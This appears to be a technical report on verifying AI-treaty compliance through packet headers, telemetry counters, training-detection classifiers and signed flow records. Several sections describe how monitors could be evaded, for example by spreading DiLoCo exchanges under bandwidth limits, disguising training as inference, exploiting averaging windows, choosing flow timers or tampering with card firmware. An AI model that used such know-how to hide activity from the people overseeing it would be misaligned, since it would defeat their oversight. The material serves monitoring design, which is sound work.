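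A 32-byte label would add less than a millionth to a 50-megabyte transfer, and Cankaya also considers the overhead negligible. The harder part would be changing the software. A network card handles memory addresses and has no information about layers or training steps, so the host's training and serving programs would have to supply the labels. These programs often combine gradients from several layers into one transfer, so the layer field would sometimes need to hold a range. The labels would also need a place in the readable part of the packet, and RoCEv2's standard headers have no field large enough for all five.

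### What happened when internet engineers debated one readable bit

Internet engineers have already argued over how much of a header outsiders should be able to read. For decades, network operators used the readable headers of TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, to estimate delays and packet loss. QUIC, a newer protocol that many websites use, encrypts most of this information.

The change is part of a wider trend. Protocols had long encrypted payloads and were starting to encrypt transport headers too, according to *Considerations around Transport Header Confidentiality* (Fairhurst and Perkins, 2021), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The paper gives three reasons for encrypting headers: it protects metadata about the communication, makes some attacks on the protocol harder, and helps prevent "ossification".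 Ossification happens when equipment in the middle of a network comes to depend on a protocol's details, so that engineers can no longer change the protocol. A treaty that required the exact fields of RoCEv2 could cause the same problem, because a host might have to renegotiate the treaty before adopting a better protocol.

After two machines set up a connection, QUIC uses a short header to reduce overhead, according to *Demystifying QUIC from the Specifications* (2025). Under the IETF's QUIC standard, *RFC 9000*, the only readable parts of this header are three bits of the first byte and a connection ID chosen by the recipient. The packet number is among the hidden fields. The connection ID is a working example of a field that is readable but authenticated, since the standard describes these IDs as "unencrypted but integrity protected".

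One of the three readable bits is the spin bit, which lets an observer measure a connection's round-trip time, meaning how long a message takes to reach the other end and for a reply to come back. It works as follows:

1. The client (a user's browser, for instance) starts by sending packets with the bit set to 0.
2. The server copies the bit from the newest packet it has received into the packets it sends back.
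3. When the client receives these, it switches to the opposite value, so its next packets carry a 1.
4. The server copies the 1, the client switches back to 0, and so on.

The value therefore changes once per round trip. If the round trip takes 40 milliseconds, an observer on the path will see about 40 milliseconds of packets marked 0, then 40 milliseconds of packets marked 1. The observer needs no key and learns nothing about the payload. An earlier draft of the proposal explains that an observer who sees both directions can also split the delay into client-side and server-side parts.

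QUIC's single spin bit led to several hundred emails and hours of discussion in the QUIC working group, according to HTTP/3 explained's *Spin Bit*. Supporters said that operators needed it to measure delay, while opponents worried that it could leak information. APNIC's *Just one QUIC bit* (2018) also reported much debate about it at the IETF's 101st meeting.

Much of the support for the bit came from companies that run networks or make equipment for them. *Adding Explicit Passive Measurability of Two-Way Latency to the QUIC Transport Protocol* (Trammell, De Vaere and colleagues, 2018) proposed a detailed version, with co-authors at AT&T Labs, Orange, Telecom Italia, Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei. One argument in favor was that a deliberate signal could reveal less than the accidental ones it replaced. *Spin Bits* (Trammell, 2019) pointed out that the TCP timestamps used to measure delay add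 10 bytes to every packet and give observers a relatively large amount of information for identifying the sender.

The main privacy concern was that round-trip times might help someone locate a user. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 40 milliseconds puts the other end at most 4,000 kilometers away. A circle of that radius covers a very large area, and delays inside the machines make the estimate even less precise. *Does It Spin?* (Kunze, Sander and Wehrle, 2023) cites earlier work by Trammell and Kühlewind that found the risk negligible.

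The IETF settled the dispute by making the bit optional, so either end can switch it off without the other's agreement. Even an end that uses it must disable it on at least one in 16 network paths or connection IDs, chosen at random. Since both ends do this independently, the signal is missing from at least about 12 percent of paths (1 − (15/16)²). The rule makes connections without the signal common, so operators have less reason to treat them as suspicious.

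Few of the largest companies adopted the spin bit. Kunze and colleagues tested more than 200 million web domains and found in May 2023 that about 10 percent of those supporting QUIC showed any activity in the bit. It was active in none of Cloudflare's 11.5 million connections, about 0.1 percent of Google's 6.2 million, and just over half of those to the web host Hostinger. More than 80 percent of the connections using the bit went to LiteSpeed web servers, so most of the adoption probably came from one software product. Google has since added support to its own QUIC software in *Add support for the latency spin bit*, but a connection uses the bit only if someone has turned on a setting and a random draw then selects the connection.

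Kunze and colleagues suggest that adoption is low partly because the bit brings no immediate benefit to the people who write QUIC software. Operators want the measurement, but the developers have to do the work. An AI treaty would have the same division, since inspectors would want the headers and the host would have to provide them. If a clause made readable fields optional, adoption could be similarly low, especially by a host with something to hide. The rule about random gaps would also be harmful in a treaty, because the IETF meant it to help connections without the signal blend in, and inspectors would want a missing field to stand out.

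The signal was also often inaccurate. In the same study, the spin bit's estimate was within 25 percent of the QUIC software's own measurement for 30.5 percent of connections that used it, but more than three times too high for 51.7 percent. The bit also counts the time a server spends preparing its reply, which is often longest at the start of a connection. The tests concentrated on that period, so longer connections might give better results. The IETF's *Delay and Loss bits* (2023) proposes a separate one-bit signal that avoids the spin bit's ambiguities when network conditions deteriorate. The designers of a treaty field would need to test it on working clusters before relying on it, because even a simple signal, honestly reported, can be inaccurate.

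### What readable headers would cost

Most of the necessary equipment already exists. The host's network cards and switches already produce the headers, though the host would need an encryption method that starts after the headers inspectors need. Cankaya estimates that reading the headers up to UDP on a 400-gigabit-per-second link would use 5 to 10 percent of the logic on a programmable chip costing about $4,000. The RDMA header comes immediately after UDP, so reading it should take little additional logic.

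Ordinary servers could also fingerprint the packets. In Amodo Design's tests, a server with 32 processor cores could calculate a keyed fingerprint for every packet on such a link when the packets were 1,500 bytes or larger. Skipping the headers made little difference to its speed. But the firm notes that this approach would need roughly one server per link, which would take up a lot of space in a large data center.

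Storage would be a bigger problem than processing. With full-sized RoCEv2 packets, a 400-gigabit link carries about 12 million packets a second. At 54 bytes each, their headers come to about 650 megabytes a second, or 56 terabytes a day. If all the compute links leaving Cankaya's example unit of 256 GPUs ran at full capacity, the headers would total almost 29 petabytes a day. Real links are not always full, but inspectors would still have to record a sample or reduce the data on the spot.

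Cankaya's sampling design would connect a splitter to every link between units and switch the recording equipment to one link at a time, at random. It would capture about 0.01 percent of the traffic and cost about $25,000 for a unit worth $12 million. A large training run repeats the same exchanges for weeks, so even a small sample should catch it many times. A short or irregular job would be easier to miss.

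The greater risk to the host is the amount of detail in each record. A recording that lets inspectors count the machines in a training job also gives them the time and size of every transfer it captures, and a rival might infer parts of the model's design from these. The parties could program the tap to discard this detail, and the host could monitor the tap's output to check that it did. But the readable headers would still be on the cable, and the host would have to trust that no other device was recording them.

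## What would inspectors get from a fixed set of telemetry fields?

A clause could limit what the host must report to a fixed list of telemetry fields. Cleartext headers would instead give inspectors a record of every packet, which is more detail than most checks need.

A name such as "network traffic" is too vague for a list of telemetry fields. Each field also needs a unit, a measuring point (where in the equipment the count happens), a sampling interval (how often the equipment takes a reading) and an averaging window (the period each reported figure covers).

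### An example list

The list below is an invented example, but existing equipment can measure something close to each field. PCIe connects a chip to the rest of its server.

| Field | Unit | Measuring point | Sampling interval | Averaging window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent to other servers | Bytes | Physical port of each network card | 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Data received from other servers | Bytes | Physical port of each network card | 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
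| Packets sent | Count | Physical port of each network card | 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Data leaving the site | Bytes | Routers at the site boundary | 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Data between chip and server | Mebibytes per second | PCIe connection of each AI chip | 1 second | 5 minutes |
| Time spent on matrix arithmetic | Percent | Each AI chip | 1 second | 5 minutes |
| Memory in use | Gigabytes | Each AI chip | 1 second | 5 minutes |
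| Power draw | Watts | Power supply of each server | 1 second | 5 minutes |

If every GPU in Cankaya's 256-GPU unit reported eight 8-byte numbers every five minutes, the reports would total about 5 megabytes a day, compared with almost 29 petabytes for packet headers.

A field can be worthless if it measures traffic at the wrong point. The Linux kernel documentation's *Ethtool counters* (2023) describes NVIDIA network cards that count traffic in the driver software, at a virtual port inside the card, and at the physical port, where the cable attaches. The ordinary byte counters at the virtual port exclude RDMA traffic, which is counted separately. AI clusters usually send gradients by RDMA, so a host that had promised to report "bytes received" could truthfully report almost no traffic during a training run. A count at the physical port should include both kinds of traffic.

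Definitions matter just as much for the chips. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2021) defines GPU utilization as the percentage of time when at least one program was running on the GPU, so a trivial program that never stops would register as 100 percent. The example list instead uses time spent on matrix arithmetic, because both training and serving consist mostly of it. NVIDIA's *GPM Enums*, a list of newer measurements, includes several such percentages, each for one type of arithmetic.

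### How the interval changes what inspectors can see

Suppose two servers each send 141 gigabytes over a 100-gigabit link in five minutes. The first is training a model and sends 4.7 gigabytes of gradients every 10 seconds. The second is serving a model with very long prompts and sends six 23.5-gigabyte KV caches at irregular times. *Lynx* (2026), which proposes a way to compress such caches, uses a cache of this size as an example and puts its transfer time over such a link at about two seconds.

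| Counter read every | Training server | Serving server |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 470 MB/s | 470 MB/s |
| 15 seconds | Alternates between about 310 and 630 MB/s | Usually zero, with about six readings near 1,570 MB/s |
| 1 second | About 4,700 MB/s in every tenth reading, otherwise zero | Six bursts of about two seconds, at up to 12,500 MB/s |

Inspectors could not tell the two servers apart with five-minute figures, but they could with 15-second figures. One-second figures would also show them the length of a training step and the size of each exchange, which the host may want to keep secret. Secrecy is a better argument for long averaging windows than storage is, because one-second reports of all eight fields would come to only about 1.4 gigabytes a day for the whole unit.

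The sampling interval matters more for power readings than for byte counts. A byte counter only goes up, so inspectors can subtract one reading from the next and account for every byte in between, even if the readings are an hour apart. A power reading covers only a moment or a short period, and the chip's own sensor may have gaps. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang and Adámek, 2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and found that on two models, the A100 and H100, the sensor sampled only 25 percent of the running time. More frequent reports would not recover the other 75 percent. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), NVIDIA GPUs also produce new power values only about ten times a second. These limits are one reason to measure power at the server's supply, as in the example list.

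### A prototype with four GPUs

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) describe a small system they built in July that is close to this design. To test bandwidth limits as a way to block training, they first had to measure the traffic. Aaron Scher, who had proposed such limits with Thiergart, supervised the project, so it is not an independent test of those limits.

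Sarbakysh and Moskvin used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, connected by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A program on each server reported the network counters every 15 seconds, and they averaged the results over five minutes. They proposed one alert when traffic between the servers exceeded 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) and another when it exceeded 2 gigabytes in an hour. The hourly rule is stricter for steady traffic because it allows an average of only 0.56 MB/s.

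| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Training (two language models, of 8 billion and 3.7 billion weights) | 1,000 to 3,000 MB/s |
| Answering text requests | About 0.01 MB/s |
| Generating images, one every two seconds | Up to 0.7 MB/s |
| Generating short videos | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |
| Low-communication training | Usually nothing, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |

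Training produced at least 100,000 times as much traffic as text inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe image generation as roughly an order of magnitude below training, but by their own numbers the difference is more than a thousandfold. Image traffic was much closer to the alert limit than to training traffic. Generating one image every two seconds produced 0.7 MB/s, or about 1.4 MB per image, so a service that made three images every four seconds would set off the alert without any training.

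Loading a model also broke the limit, because a server has to receive the model's weights before it can answer requests. This caused a brief spike at the start of each run. The largest text model in the test had 70 billion weights, or 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which would take about 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest exempting rare bursts, or sending the weights through a server that the inspectors trust, which would check them. They also point out that loading moves data in only one direction, whereas gradients go both ways. This is why the example list has separate fields for data sent and received.

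The low-communication test simulated an attempt to cheat using DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains its own copy of the model for many steps and occasionally combines its changes with the others'. With an exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The traffic spikes were still at least 150 times the alert level, so the system detected them.

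A more patient cheater could spread each exchange over hours or days. For the model with 8 billion weights, each of the two servers sends about 16 gigabytes per exchange, which takes eight hours under the 2-gigabyte hourly rule. For a model of 100 billion weights with many copies, each copy sends almost 400 gigabytes, which takes more than eight days. A 90-day run would then have time for about 11 exchanges. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether training works with exchanges that rare. They consider better low-communication training methods the main threat to their approach.

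They acknowledge that a test of this size can establish little. The 70-billion-weight model ran on a single server, so they did not measure the traffic of a text model answering requests while split across servers, as large commercial models are. They also left out common techniques such as KV caching, and did not try reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and then learns from their scores. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference and relatively little gradient exchange, so a large run might look more like serving than their training tests did. They call the prototype "trivially spoofable" because the host's own software took and reported the measurements.

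### Checking the estimate for a large model

To argue that the difference would hold for large models, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated the traffic of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. For training, they assume that a node (a group of chips that works as one unit) sends and receives a full gradient at every step, with two bytes per weight and 10 seconds per step:

671 billion × 2 bytes × 2 / 10 seconds ≈ 268,000 MB/s

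For inference, they assume a node of 72 GPUs, each producing 10,000 tokens a second, with two bytes per token:

10,000 × 72 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB/s

The arithmetic is right, and the ratio is about 186,000 to one. But the estimate of 1.4 MB/s is above the paper's own limit of 1 MB/s, so a node doing only honest inference would set off the alert. Elsewhere the paper gives the limit as 1 to 10 megabits per second, which is at most 1.25 MB/s and still below the estimate.

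Two bytes also cover only the number that identifies a token. At Cankaya's figure of 250 bytes per token, which includes formatting, the same node would send 180 MB/s. The training figure may be too high, because a copy of the model may be spread over several nodes that each exchange only their own part of the gradient. With four nodes per copy, each node would exchange about 67,000 MB/s. That is still more than 300 times the higher inference estimate, so an inspector could easily tell ordinary training from serving.

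Low-communication training is the harder case. If the parties raised the limit to 180 MB/s to make room for honest serving, a node could send the whole 1.34-terabyte gradient in about two hours, or 750 steps of 10 seconds each. The DiLoCo test exchanged data every 500 steps, so a cheater might only need to exchange data somewhat less often to stay within the limit. A host could avoid most of the overhead by adding the formatting outside the monitored link, and inspectors would have good reason to insist that it do so.

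### Serving can need a fast network too

The estimate also leaves out KV caches, which many providers now have to send between two sets of servers, as DeepSeek does. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured how fast a group of eight GPUs produces these caches. With prompts of about 32,000 tokens, the model MiniMax-M2.5 produced about 60 gigabits per second, or 7,500 MB/s. That is more than twice the highest training traffic in the four-GPU prototype. Models designed for smaller caches mostly produced between 1 and 8 gigabits per second, which is still at least 100 times the proposed limit.

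A limit on traffic between individual servers would therefore fail at a site that serves models this way. The parties could instead limit traffic between larger groups of servers, so that caches stay within a group, but a host could then also train larger models within a group without exceeding the limit. DeepSeek's arrangement would need a group of at least 22 servers, or 176 GPUs at eight per server, compared with 128 chips in Scher and Thiergart's example group.

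Larger groups might not be enough in future either. Moonshot's paper proposes sending caches between data centers, and reports that this raised serving throughput by 54 percent in a case study with one of the company's own models. It estimates that a cluster of 512 GPUs would send about 170 gigabits per second to other sites. If providers adopt this, heavy traffic across any boundary could be a normal part of serving. Inspectors could still use the direction of traffic to help tell serving from training. Servers that read prompts mostly send caches and servers that write answers mostly receive them, while machines that combine gradients send and receive similar amounts.

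### Recognizing training from a chip's own counters

Network counters cannot detect training that stays inside one server or group, but counters on the chips might. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) tested this by reading nine of the counters built into NVIDIA GPUs once a second, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and PCIe traffic. The dataset has 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 runs were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific computing.

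The classifier was a random forest, a program that builds several hundred decision trees from labeled examples and combines their votes. It determines whether a chip is doing AI work and, if so, whether that work is training. It classified 98.2 percent of 30-second windows correctly.

A large site would still produce many false alarms. The false-positive rate was 3.06 percent, and a day has 2,880 such windows, so a chip that did only permitted work would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips looked suspicious for a long time. That works if the errors are random, but if the program consistently misclassifies one kind of permitted work as training, it will keep flagging every chip that does that work.

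Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds trying to fool their own classifier with 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chip down, mixing training with inference and imitating cryptocurrency mining. A classifier trained only on undisguised work often failed, and it missed one disguise completely. They then trained it on all the disguises except one and tested it on the one left out. Excluding two families in which the evader knew how the classifier worked, it detected 95.2 percent of the training on average. It caught at least 99.6 percent in every family that spread training over several GPUs, the kind of training that matters most for a treaty on large runs. Its worst result outside the two excluded families was 59 percent, for training that kept the GPU's utilization low.

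When the evader knew how the classifier worked, detection of new disguises fell to 87 percent for ordinary training and 43 percent for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of weights added to the model. The evader also hid the LoRA updates among large amounts of inference. In one trick, the evader trained for four seconds across the boundary between two five-second averaging windows, so that training filled less than half of each.

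A clause that required only five-minute averages could not supply the data for this method. The classifier distinguishes training from inference only by how the readings vary, for example whether power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The host would have to report one-second readings, or at least some statistics on the variation within each five-minute window. The study also used at most eight GPUs per run, tested only NVIDIA chips, and assumed that nobody had tampered with the counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that a well-resourced adversary can modify or virtualize current GPUs, which offer little telemetry that an outsider could trust.

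One answer is to measure power at a point where the host's software can't alter the reading. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this by clamping a current probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 GPU. From five-second recordings, they could tell training, inference and other work apart with 97 percent accuracy. They detected LoRA training hidden among inference at rates of 48 to 88 percent, which rose to at least 98 percent when they added a rule based on the brief dip in power as a model updates its weights.

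Kimpson (November 2026) used a similar probe in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* but gave the detector no examples of training. The detector learned what the host's declared work looked like and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden in ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This suits a treaty under which hosts declare their workloads, but the test used one GPU and a model with only 168 million weights. A host could also sabotage the method by training while the inspectors recorded the declared work. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold completely hid one of the test runs.

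Chip counters and network counters are most useful together. Chip counters can suggest that a machine is training, but they don't show how many machines are working on the same model. Suppose a site has declared that it only serves models. If one server appears to be training and exchanges little data with the others, it is probably running a small job. If 500 servers appear to be training at the same time and send and receive equal amounts of data, inspectors would have strong grounds for asking questions. They might also ask about chips that stay busy all day while almost no data leaves the site, although the explanation could be innocent, such as internal research.

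### What a host would object to

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose that the host install monitoring software supplied by the inspector. Few governments would let a rival's program run on every server that holds their companies' model weights, even if it only read counters. The host could insist on writing the software itself, or on inspecting and compiling the source code, but the inspectors would then want assurance that the host was running the agreed version.

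Hosts would also dispute how harmless the fields are. Rahman and Tajdari call their counters privacy-preserving because reading them gives no access to weights, training data or program code. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the architecture and even the weights of neural networks from physical signals. Those attacks used much more detailed measurements than one reading per second, and five-minute averages would reveal far less than per-second readings. Hosts would therefore want long averaging windows, while inspectors would want short ones to recognize training.

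The alarms would burden the host. AI companies use many of their chips for experiments, some of which involve small training runs that the treaty in this example permits. A host would not want to explain each of these runs to a foreign government, especially if the explanation revealed what its researchers were trying.

The two sides would also disagree about whether to publish the test that inspectors apply to the fields. If the test is secret, a host can't be sure in advance that its ordinary work will pass, and it might suspect the inspectors of changing the rules to suit an accusation. But publishing the test would let a host design its training to pass, as the evaders did when they had access to Rahman and Tajdari's classifier.

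## What would inspectors get from signed flow summaries?

A flow summary shows how much data a server sent to each destination. Inspectors could see, for example, that server A sent 49 gigabytes to server B in one second and almost nothing to any other machine. A telemetry field such as "data sent to other servers" gives only one total for each network card, so it doesn't show which machines received the data.

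Summaries from network cards would also give the host more freedom to encrypt than summaries from switches would. The card can record a packet's original addresses before encrypting it, so the host could send all its traffic through encrypted tunnels and still report which machines exchanged data. A switch receives the packet only after encryption, so a tunnel would hide the original addresses from it.

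### How a device builds a flow summary

Network operators already use flow summaries to bill customers, plan capacity and look for attacks. The usual standard is IPFIX (IP Flow Information Export), published by the IETF. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during a certain time interval and share certain properties. The observation point can be a single port or a group of ports. The shared properties are called the "flow key", which is traditionally the "5-tuple": source and destination addresses, source and destination port numbers, and transport protocol.

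For each packet, the device does the following:

1. It reads the fields of the flow key from the headers.
2. It looks for an open record with the same key and starts a new one if there is none.
3. It adds one to the record's packet count and the packet's size to its byte count.
4. It updates the time of the most recent packet.

Two timers determine when the device closes a record, as Extreme Networks' *Flow Expiration Criteria* explains for the company's switches. The inactive timer closes a record when no packet has arrived for a set time. The active timer closes the record of a long-lasting flow after a maximum period, and the switch immediately opens another. The software that collects the records then has to join those that belong to the same flow.

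These timers affect what inspectors can learn. In the earlier example of 50 model copies, each spread over 8 servers, a server holds 10 of the 80 layers. In every training step, it sends its neighbor 98 blocks of 50 megabytes per layer, or 49 gigabytes in all. Suppose a step takes 10 seconds and the server has one 400-gigabit network card, which needs about a second to send this amount. With an inactive timer of 5 seconds, the card would write a separate record for each step. With an inactive timer of 15 seconds and an active timer of 60, it would write one record for every six steps, which would show a total of 294 gigabytes but not the pauses between steps. A host that could choose its own timers could therefore hide when its training steps occur without falsifying any records.

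The 5-tuple also does not always distinguish between connections in AI clusters. All RoCEv2 traffic uses the same destination port, and two connections between the same machines can share a source port, in which case the card would combine them in one record. The parties could prevent this by adding the RDMA queue pair to the flow key. IPFIX allows this because a device sends the collector a template that defines the fields in its records, and organizations can define their own fields. The template has a similar role to the interpretive data that START I required.

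### Counting every packet or only some of them

IPFIX lets a device build its records from a sample of packets. If the device selects one packet in 4,096 at random, it multiplies its counts by 4,096 to estimate the real totals. With *k* packets in the sample, the typical error is about 1/√*k*.

The 49-gigabyte exchange consists of almost 12 million packets, so the sample would contain about 2,900 of them and the estimate would typically be within 2 percent. A short text answer of 20 packets would have a 0.5 percent chance of appearing in the sample. Sampling would therefore reveal large gradient exchanges, but it would not give inspectors a complete list of the machines a server had contacted. Inspectors would also need assurance that the selection was random, because a host that could predict which packets the device would count could send its forbidden traffic in the others.

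Another way to save memory is a sketch, a small table of counters that many flows share. *TRUSTSKETCH* (Cheng, Apostolaki and colleagues, 2024) describes a common type, the Count-Min Sketch. It has several rows of counters, each with its own hash function that assigns every flow to one counter in the row. When a packet arrives, the device adds one to its flow's counter in each row. Other flows that share a counter can only make it larger, so the smallest of a flow's counters is the best estimate of its packet count. The estimate may be too high but never too low, which is the safer error for inspectors looking for large transfers. The paper's version needed 200 kilobytes of memory.

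Full counting may be practical in a training cluster, however, because a server in a ring all-reduce sends most of its data to one neighbor, whereas a network card on a busy web server may handle a great many short connections. Full counts also allow checks that estimates do not. For example, if inspectors know that a transfer was exactly 980 blocks of 50 megabytes, they can compare it with the declared size of the model.

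### An example record

A signed record for one step of this exchange might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Device and port | Card 0317, port 1 |
| Source address | 10.0.3.17 |
| Destination address | 10.0.3.18 |
| Source port | 49212 |
| Destination port | 4791 (RoCEv2) |
| Transport protocol | UDP |
| First packet | 14:03:10.102 |
| Last packet | 14:03:11.164 |
| Packets | 11,963,840 |
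| Bytes | 49,526,424,640 |
| Reason for closing | No packet for 5 seconds |
| Record number | 88,412 |
| Hash of record 88,411 | 5c1e…a07b |
| Signature | 9f42…d3e8 |

The byte count is about 1 percent above 49 gigabytes because it includes most of each packet's headers and a checksum. Server B's acknowledgments travel in the opposite direction, so they form a separate flow with its own record.

If each of the 256 cards in Cankaya's example unit wrote two such records a second, at 200 bytes each, the unit would produce about 9 gigabytes a day. That is roughly 1,800 times as much as the five-minute telemetry reports, but less than a millionth of the 29 petabytes of packet headers.

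### How signing and chaining work

The host can edit an unsigned flow record. *What's (Not) Validating Network Paths* (2018), a survey of ways to check which route packets took, warns that methods based on traffic statistics are vulnerable to attack if they lack cryptographic protection. IPFIX can use TLS to protect records on their way to the collector, but that protection ends when they arrive, so it would not help inspectors who later receive a copy from the host.

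A signature stays with the record. The card would create it as follows:

1. **Create the keys.** When the card first starts, it generates a secret key, which never leaves the card, and a matching public key, which the inspectors receive.
2. **Calculate a hash.** A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different one. When the card closes record number *n*, with contents *rₙ*, it calculates *hₙ* = H(*n*, *rₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*), where *hₙ₋₁* is the hash of the previous record.
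3. **Sign the hash.** The card uses its secret key *sk* to calculate the signature *σₙ* = Sign(*sk*; *hₙ*), and sends it with the record.
4. **Check the result.** The inspectors recalculate the hash from the record they received and use the public key to test whether the signature matches it.

Inspectors can use the public key to check signatures but not to create them. This avoids the problem with the shared-key tags described earlier, which either side could have written. If the two states disagree about a signed record, a third party can also check it.

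Each record contains the hash of the previous one, which links the records in a chain. Suppose the host deletes record 88,412. Inspectors will notice that the numbering skips from 88,411 to 88,413. If the host renumbers the later records to close the gap, their hashes change and their signatures no longer match. Even if the records weren't numbered, inspectors could detect the deletion because the next record contains the missing record's hash. To repair the chain, the host would have to sign every later record again, which it can't do without the card's secret key.

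Chaining does not reveal records missing from the end of the chain. A host could withhold the latest hundred records and claim that the card had failed, and the remaining records would still form a valid chain. The clause would therefore need a fixed delivery schedule, perhaps every few minutes. An idle card could send an empty record to show that it was still working, which fits IPFIX's definition of a flow because a flow can contain no packets. Some failures will be real, so inspectors would also need to know whether the server kept running after its card stopped sending records.

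The times in a record depend on the card's clock, which the host may be able to set. Inspectors could limit false times by sending each card a new random number every hour to include in its next record. The card could not have signed that record before the number existed, so if inspectors receive the record ten minutes after sending the number, they know the card signed it within those ten minutes.

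None of this requires much computation. On a busy 400-gigabit link, the card has to update its counts about 12 million times a second, but it signs only when it closes a record. It could also sign one hash for a whole batch of records. *Towards Verifiable Network Telemetry without Special Purpose Hardware* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in which each router publishes a hash of its latest flow records every five seconds. These hashes are then used to prove facts about the records without revealing them.

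### What a valid signature proves

*VeriRouter* (2026), a paper on verifiable routing of requests to language models, gives the standard account, in which a valid signature lets a verifier detect changes to the signed message and attribute the signature to whoever holds the secret key. A valid signature on a flow record therefore shows that the numbers were signed with card 0317's key and have not been changed since.

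A signature proves only that a record came from a particular card, so a card that counts wrongly will still produce a valid signature. If its firmware (the software built into the device) leaves out RDMA traffic, for example, the card might sign a record of 2 megabytes for the step in which it sent 49 gigabytes.

An and colleagues explicitly assume that routers record traffic faithfully, and they defend only against an operator who changes the records afterward. This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to let customers and regulators check an internet provider's claims about its service. A provider usually buys its routers from another company and has many other uses for accurate records. But a state that planned to break a treaty would have a much stronger reason to tamper with the routers before they recorded anything.

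*Verifiable Telemetry Ledgers for Resource-Constrained Environments* (El Khatabi, 2026), a technical proposal for low-powered devices, has a similar gap. A gateway collects measurements, combines each day's under one hash and registers the hash with an outside timestamp service. This makes later changes detectable, but the hash doesn't show whether the gateway discarded a measurement before adding it to the day's file.

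Signed records can also be accurate but incomplete. The host could install an extra network card without a signing key, or connect two servers with a cable that bypasses the reporting devices. Inspectors would have to look for such connections during visits or compare the records of devices at both ends of a link.

Signatures do help inspectors identify a particular server. In all three designs, a network address alone is not enough, because a host can give any machine any address. A signing key belongs to one physical card, which inspectors could find, seal and list. They would still need to check that nobody had moved the card to another server.

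### Who makes and controls the card

Inspectors could use remote attestation to check what software a card is running. A small startup program on the card, which nobody can change, calculates the firmware's hash before loading it. The inspectors send the card a random number so that the host can't replay an old answer. The card uses a second key, installed by the manufacturer, to sign that number, the firmware's hash and the public key for its flow records. The inspectors check that the hash matches a version of the firmware that both states have examined.

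*Network Path Attestation* (Torrisi, 2025), a master's thesis, applies the idea to routers. Its system uses hardware-based attestation to check whether the routers that might carry sensitive traffic are trustworthy.

Attestation has limits even if the cryptography is sound. Cheng and colleagues point out that it checks a program only before it runs, so an attacker could still change the program's behavior afterward, for instance by modifying the software libraries it uses. The agreed firmware could also contain a mistake that neither state noticed. And a host has the cards in its own building for years, so a wealthy state could take some apart to try to extract their keys, which would let it sign any records it liked.

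The manufacturer matters as well, because it decides which keys belong to genuine cards. Suppose that American and Chinese inspectors visit each other's data centers and all the cards come from NVIDIA, an American company. The Chinese inspectors would have to trust NVIDIA's assurance that the cards in an American data center were genuine, even though the US government might be able to pressure NVIDIA. The American inspectors would have more reason to trust the cards in a Chinese data center, but China might suspect that those cards did more than count packets. Using Chinese cards in both places would reverse these worries.

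The company that runs the card may be different from the one that made it. Each of NVIDIA's BlueField network cards is a small computer with a processor separate from the server's. NVIDIA's deployment guide *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) describes a "zero trust" arrangement for the 400-gigabit BlueField-3. The server can use the card as an ordinary network connection but cannot access its management functions. Administrators control the card through a separate network.

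This arrangement protects a data center's operator from whoever is using the server, such as a customer who has rented it. Under a treaty, however, the operator is part of the host, so the party that inspectors distrust would control the cards. Inspectors could ask for the management access themselves or share it with the host, for example by requiring both states to approve any firmware change. But the host might refuse because of what the cards can see. The setup in NVIDIA's guide includes Argus, a service on the card that examines the server's memory to detect attacks and can report which programs are running and how many bytes a suspicious connection has transferred. This could reveal far more than a metadata clause allows, so the host would want proof that Argus was switched off.

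### What engineers have built so far

Cheng and colleagues' system comes closest of these projects to producing trustworthy traffic records at high speed. They designed it to protect a cloud company's traffic counts from a customer who had broken into the software that controls the server. When they altered 20 percent of a sketch's counters, as such an attacker could, some of its results were wrong by as much as 100 percent. Injecting extra packets equal to 5 percent of the traffic caused errors of up to 40 percent.

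The sketch runs in an enclave, a type of trusted execution environment, so that an attacker cannot change the program or its counters. But packets pass through ordinary memory between the enclave and the network card, where an attacker could add, remove or alter them. The enclave and the card therefore each calculate a keyed tag over the headers of the packets they handled, and compare tags every second. If the tags differ, the system raises an alarm.

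In an early version, the two sides compared tags after a fixed number of packets. Cheng and colleagues found that an attacker could defeat this by dropping every packet, because the count would never trigger a comparison. They switched to timers so that a lack of packets also raises an alarm. Signed flow records need a delivery schedule for the same reason.

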